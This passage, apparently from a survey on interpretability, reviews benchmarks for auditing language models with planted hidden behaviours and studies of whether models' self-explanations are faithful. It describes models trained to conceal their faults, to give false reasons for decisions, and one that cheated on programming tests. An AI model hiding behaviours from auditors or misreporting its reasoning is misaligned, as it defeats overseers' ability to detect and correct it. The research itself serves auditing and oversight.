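The best tools were therefore more elaborate ways of questioning the model. Tools that read or changed its internal activity improved on ordinary chat only for some models. The improvement was clearest for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting the fault, where five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, these tools averaged 3 to 4 points below chat. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than about two points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

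The averages hide some successes on individual models. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, so the investigator asked about policy until the bias appeared. But the investigator succeeded in 15 attempts when the helper model wrote prompts for it.

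The investigator scored low partly because it used its tools poorly. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available without the helper. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Human specialists might have followed up that clue, so the low scores are weaker evidence about how well the tools would work for experts.

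Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to reach one conclusion.

### Comparing tools with the model's own account

Questioning may work well because the model gives a truthful account of itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether models did so. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of them. The researchers trained a third of the models to give the true reason for their decisions, a third to give a false reason based on other facts, and a third to give no reason.

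The language model GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions and tried to work out the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then used the proposed rule to predict 90 more. This is forward simulation with automated participants, and the version with only the ten decisions is the baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Available in addition to the ten decisions | No reason trained | True reason trained | False reason trained |
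|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a related attribution method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them was at least as good as using any tool. When they were false, asking was slightly worse than having only the examples, and RelP was the most helpful. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

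RelP was better at showing which facts mattered than its effect on predictions suggests. When the models had no training in giving reasons, GPT-5.1 scored 78.4 out of 100 with RelP and 61.6 without it for naming the right facts and no others. But to predict correctly, GPT-5.1 also needed to know each rule's thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough, and these were difficult to infer from ten examples. When rules used four facts, only 57% to 61% of predictions were correct, regardless of the tool.

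Zhong and colleagues also found that gradient and RelP scores depended heavily on whether the rule used a fact. Most of the other tools' outputs varied with which fact they concerned, but hardly at all with whether that fact affected the decision. This suggests that the tools failed partly because their outputs lacked the needed information, not only because GPT-5.1 read them badly.

Automated investigators can therefore do better with some tools than with simple questioning, but the gains are modest and depend on the model being investigated. Neither benchmark tested whether people would gain as much.

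### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Some planted faults are close to natural ones. Kaur and colleagues took theirs from problems that data scientists had described. The hospital tag also resembles a natural fault that Adebayo and colleagues mention, in which a real network detected hip fractures partly by recognising the type of scanner. But a scanner may affect the whole image invisibly, more like the blur than the tag, and the heatmaps did worst on the blur.

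Faults planted in language models may be too easy to find. Researchers usually add them after ordinary training, with a small set of examples about one subject. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues found that this changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily tools can reveal a planted habit. They built 61 small models with harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often. Tools still revealed the habit much more easily in some models than in others. Models that had acquired the habit during a normal stage of training were usually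 among the hardest to investigate.

They then trained 96 more models on the answers of models that already had a habit. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right answer 16% of the time for these new models and 41% of the time for the originals. The same tool can therefore look good or poor on the same fault, depending on how the researchers planted it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) allows a similar comparison, because it applies *Pando*'s procedure to 80 planted rules, each trained into a model in two ways.

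Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted faults are informative even if the faults are unrealistic, because a tool that fails on an easy case is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is reasonable for the short rules they used, but planted faults are not always easier to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* were specifically trained not to admit their behaviour, while a natural fault might show up in the first conversation.

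Planting a fault also leaves a model's other faults in place. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove unwanted behaviours that the original model already had, and they gave credit only for finding the planted one, so an investigator who found one of the others would have received none.

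## Language models that explain themselves, and simulated participants

In the *Pando* experiments, asking a model for its reasons helped when the reasons were true and slightly hurt when they were false. The researchers knew which models gave true reasons because they had trained those models to do so. Nobody knows whether the reasons an ordinary language model gives are true. It writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to describe the computation that produced the answer.

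Language models' explanations tend to score well on plausibility whether or not they are faithful, because the models learn from text that people wrote, including people's explanations of their own decisions, and developers often train them further on answers that people approve of. A reader can therefore learn little about the model from fluency alone. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), one model predicted another model's answers better when it saw the sentence that had most influenced those answers. When it saw the same evidence rewritten as smoother prose, it did hardly better than with no explanation.

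### Predicting answers to related questions

A reader who cannot check a model's explanation against its computation can still check it against the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) called this test counterfactual simulatability. The tested model answers a question and explains its answer, and a language model writes related questions. A person uses the explanation to predict how the tested model will answer them, and the researcher compares those predictions with its actual answers.

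In their example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" about pork belly too, but it answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer. The table adds three invented questions to this real one.

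| Related question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Do most restaurants in Morocco serve ham? | No | No |
| Does Casablanca have an airport? | None | Not counted |

Precision is the share of correct inferences among the questions that allow one, here 2/3. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

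generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "is" and "in". The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of seven distinct words, which gives 0.43. Neither shares a word with the third, so the average over the three pairs is 0.14 and generality is 0.86. If the third question had been "Is it hard to find bacon in Casablanca?", generality would have been 0.52.

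On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had a precision between 81% and 84%. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the model reasoned in writing before answering (chain of thought) or justified its answer afterwards. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (about 0.02), although different people's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

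The precision figures lack a baseline. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and ignored the explanations might have predicted the related answers nearly as well, if the related questions were about as hard. But the explanations clearly affected people's inferences, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

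Yes-or-no questions also make this test easy to score. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions. The team suspects that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones, since a reader may understand the model's reasoning and still not know which facts it has.

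### Explanations from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

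normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 75% to 83%, they remove 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.32. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

Most of this gain remained when the explanations came from a different model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The score fell from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other families. The drop is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the replacement explanations were still about nine tenths as useful.

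Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

No people took part in these main tests. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 volunteers, mostly regular users of language models, who predicted GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 with explanations, much more than any gain in accuracy could justify.

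Some of the participants' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. Some did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. Others relied on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### Reading a model's displayed reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers often show it to users. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this reasoning affect later ones. They removed one sentence from DeepSeek-R1's or Qwen-3's reasoning about a school mathematics problem, then had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

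Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. Only one had, and participants were given a hint about how the later sentence would change. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Neither taking longer nor having experience with AI improved accuracy. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text but 21% on Qwen-3's, which suggests that something in Qwen-3's text led readers to choose the wrong sentences. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40% of the time.

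One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model instead started to write about what it should find first. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

This example also suggests a limit to the result, because removing the remark changed what the model wrote next but perhaps not how it solved the problem or its final answer. The method also cannot test the sentence immediately before the one in question, where readers might find the connection easiest to see. The study is good evidence that people cannot reconstruct how the text was generated by reading it, but they may still be able to use the text to find an arithmetic mistake or predict an answer.

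In a controlled study in *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025), people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. But if the text does not describe the model's computation, a clearer diagram of the text can still leave readers wrong about that computation.

### Asking a language model instead of a person

Mayne and colleagues used language models in place of human participants in their tests. Other researchers have proposed this as a general substitute for user studies. Such simulated participants don't need to be fitted to human answers, unlike the virtual participants in CoAX, or trained on solved examples, unlike the simulated user in the fraud research.

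The researcher writes a prompt containing the instructions, any practice examples, the explanation and the question, sometimes with a description of the person to imitate. The model answers many times, with a setting that makes its answers vary. The researcher averages the answers for each explanation and checks whether the explanations come out in the same order as they did with people. A common score for this is Spearman's rank correlation:

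ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of explanations and d is the difference between an explanation's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With three explanations, swapping two adjacent ones in one ranking gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) was an early trial in which seven language models repeated a user study comparing two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though agreement varied with the model and with how much of the session it retained. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* extended the approach to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using adaptations of five human studies.

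| What people did in the original study | Items compared | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to judge blood alcohol | 3 explanations | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Classified incomes with an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rated their interest in a recommended film | 6 explanations | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Improved a medical model by editing its data | 3 explanations | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
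| Rated their willingness to act after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average of 0.65 is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that ranked three items at random would score 0.5 or better half of the time. The human rankings may also be partly due to chance. In the blood-alcohol study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with the three kinds of explanation, but the analysis treats that order as certain.

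Unlike the other figures, the loan figures measure how strongly simulated participants preferred plans that required smaller changes. People also preferred such plans, but only moderately, so a correlation of 1.00 would have resembled people less than a moderate one. Leaving this study out raises the average only to 0.68, but the models with the highest loan scores did not necessarily imitate people best.

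A simulated participant can have the wrong average scores and still rank explanations correctly. Suppose people score 63.6% with one explanation and 59.0% with another, and the language model overestimates these scores by 10 and 12 points. It still ranks the first explanation higher, by 2.6 points. If it instead overestimates the second score by 16 points, the order reverses. Rankings are safest when people's scores differ widely between explanations, but a researcher cannot know how much they differ before testing people.

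### Where simulated and human answers diverge

Simulated participants often know too much about a task to test explanations fairly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* excluded a second advice task, on short biographies, from its main results because the models were highly accurate without advice. For the blood-alcohol study, the researchers replaced the real formula with invented relationships between unnamed features so that the models could not recall the answer. This made the test fairer, but the models were no longer doing the task that people had done.

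Language models may also use explanations differently from people. In the study by Hong and Roth, GPT-3.5's predictions matched those of people on about 60% of yes-or-no questions. The more capable GPT-4.1 did no better, at about 57% when averaged over the published breakdown. The language models also appeared to gain far more from explanations than people did, but the scoring exaggerated the difference, because people had to guess while a model could decline to answer and be marked wrong.

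On one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66% to 81%, mostly because it attempted 92% of the questions instead of 77%. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had answered the skipped questions by coin toss, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15.

Chen and colleagues had found much closer agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But their annotators had passed an exam and applied a strict rule about what an explanation logically implied. A language model may imitate a careful annotator better than it imitates an ordinary user, who may skim or skip the explanation, as many people probably did in the meal experiments.

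Researchers also use language models to rate explanations, and how well the models agree with people depends on the quality being rated. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for conciseness but 0.64 for whether an explanation distinguished one class from another. Yet in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three models accepted about 90% of explanations of software failures as brief enough, while people accepted 58%. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' ratings and people's ratings in its user study. Two of its three models agreed closely about trustworthiness, so agreement between models can't replace checking their ratings against people's.

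Small changes to the prompt can matter too. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), stating a different goal changed the models' ratings of understanding but had no significant effect on people's ratings. Models can also miss changes that people would notice. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not react as people do when a small rewording changes a question's meaning, and argues that they cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data.

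### Running the simulated test first

A simulated test seems to ease Greenberg and Buxton's worry about testing too early, because a team can run it on a rough draft in an afternoon, change the draft and run it again, without taking any expert's time. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models to compare concept-based explanations, presents its results as an approximation that can justify running human studies later.

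But a simulated test can discard good ideas too, and its errors are harder to reduce. A small user study misses good ideas mostly through chance, so recruiting more people helps. Suppose three of ten good ideas help people by saving them effort, and a language model gains nothing from them because it doesn't tire. A simulated test would miss those three ideas whether it had 100 simulated participants or 100,000. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 100 answers per model were enough to reproduce about 93% of the comparisons in that model's full results. This shows that the results are repeatable, but not that people would agree with them.

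As with computed scores, the risk is greatest for new kinds of explanation, because there are no human results to check against and the model's training data probably contains little about how people respond to such explanations. Like a deletion score, a simulated score is a proxy measure, even though the simulated participant answers in sentences.

Using simulated participants is easier to defend for improving a study's design than for deciding its result. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having simulated respondents answer a draft questionnaire, then reading their reasoning to see whether they interpret the questions consistently. If several misread a question, the researcher can reword it before paying human participants, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The same kind of trial could reveal that an explanation gives away the answer, or that the task is easy without one.

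A team that uses simulated scores to choose between designs can test the highest-scoring ones with people, along with a few picked at random from the rest, to see how often the scores lead it to reject designs that help people.
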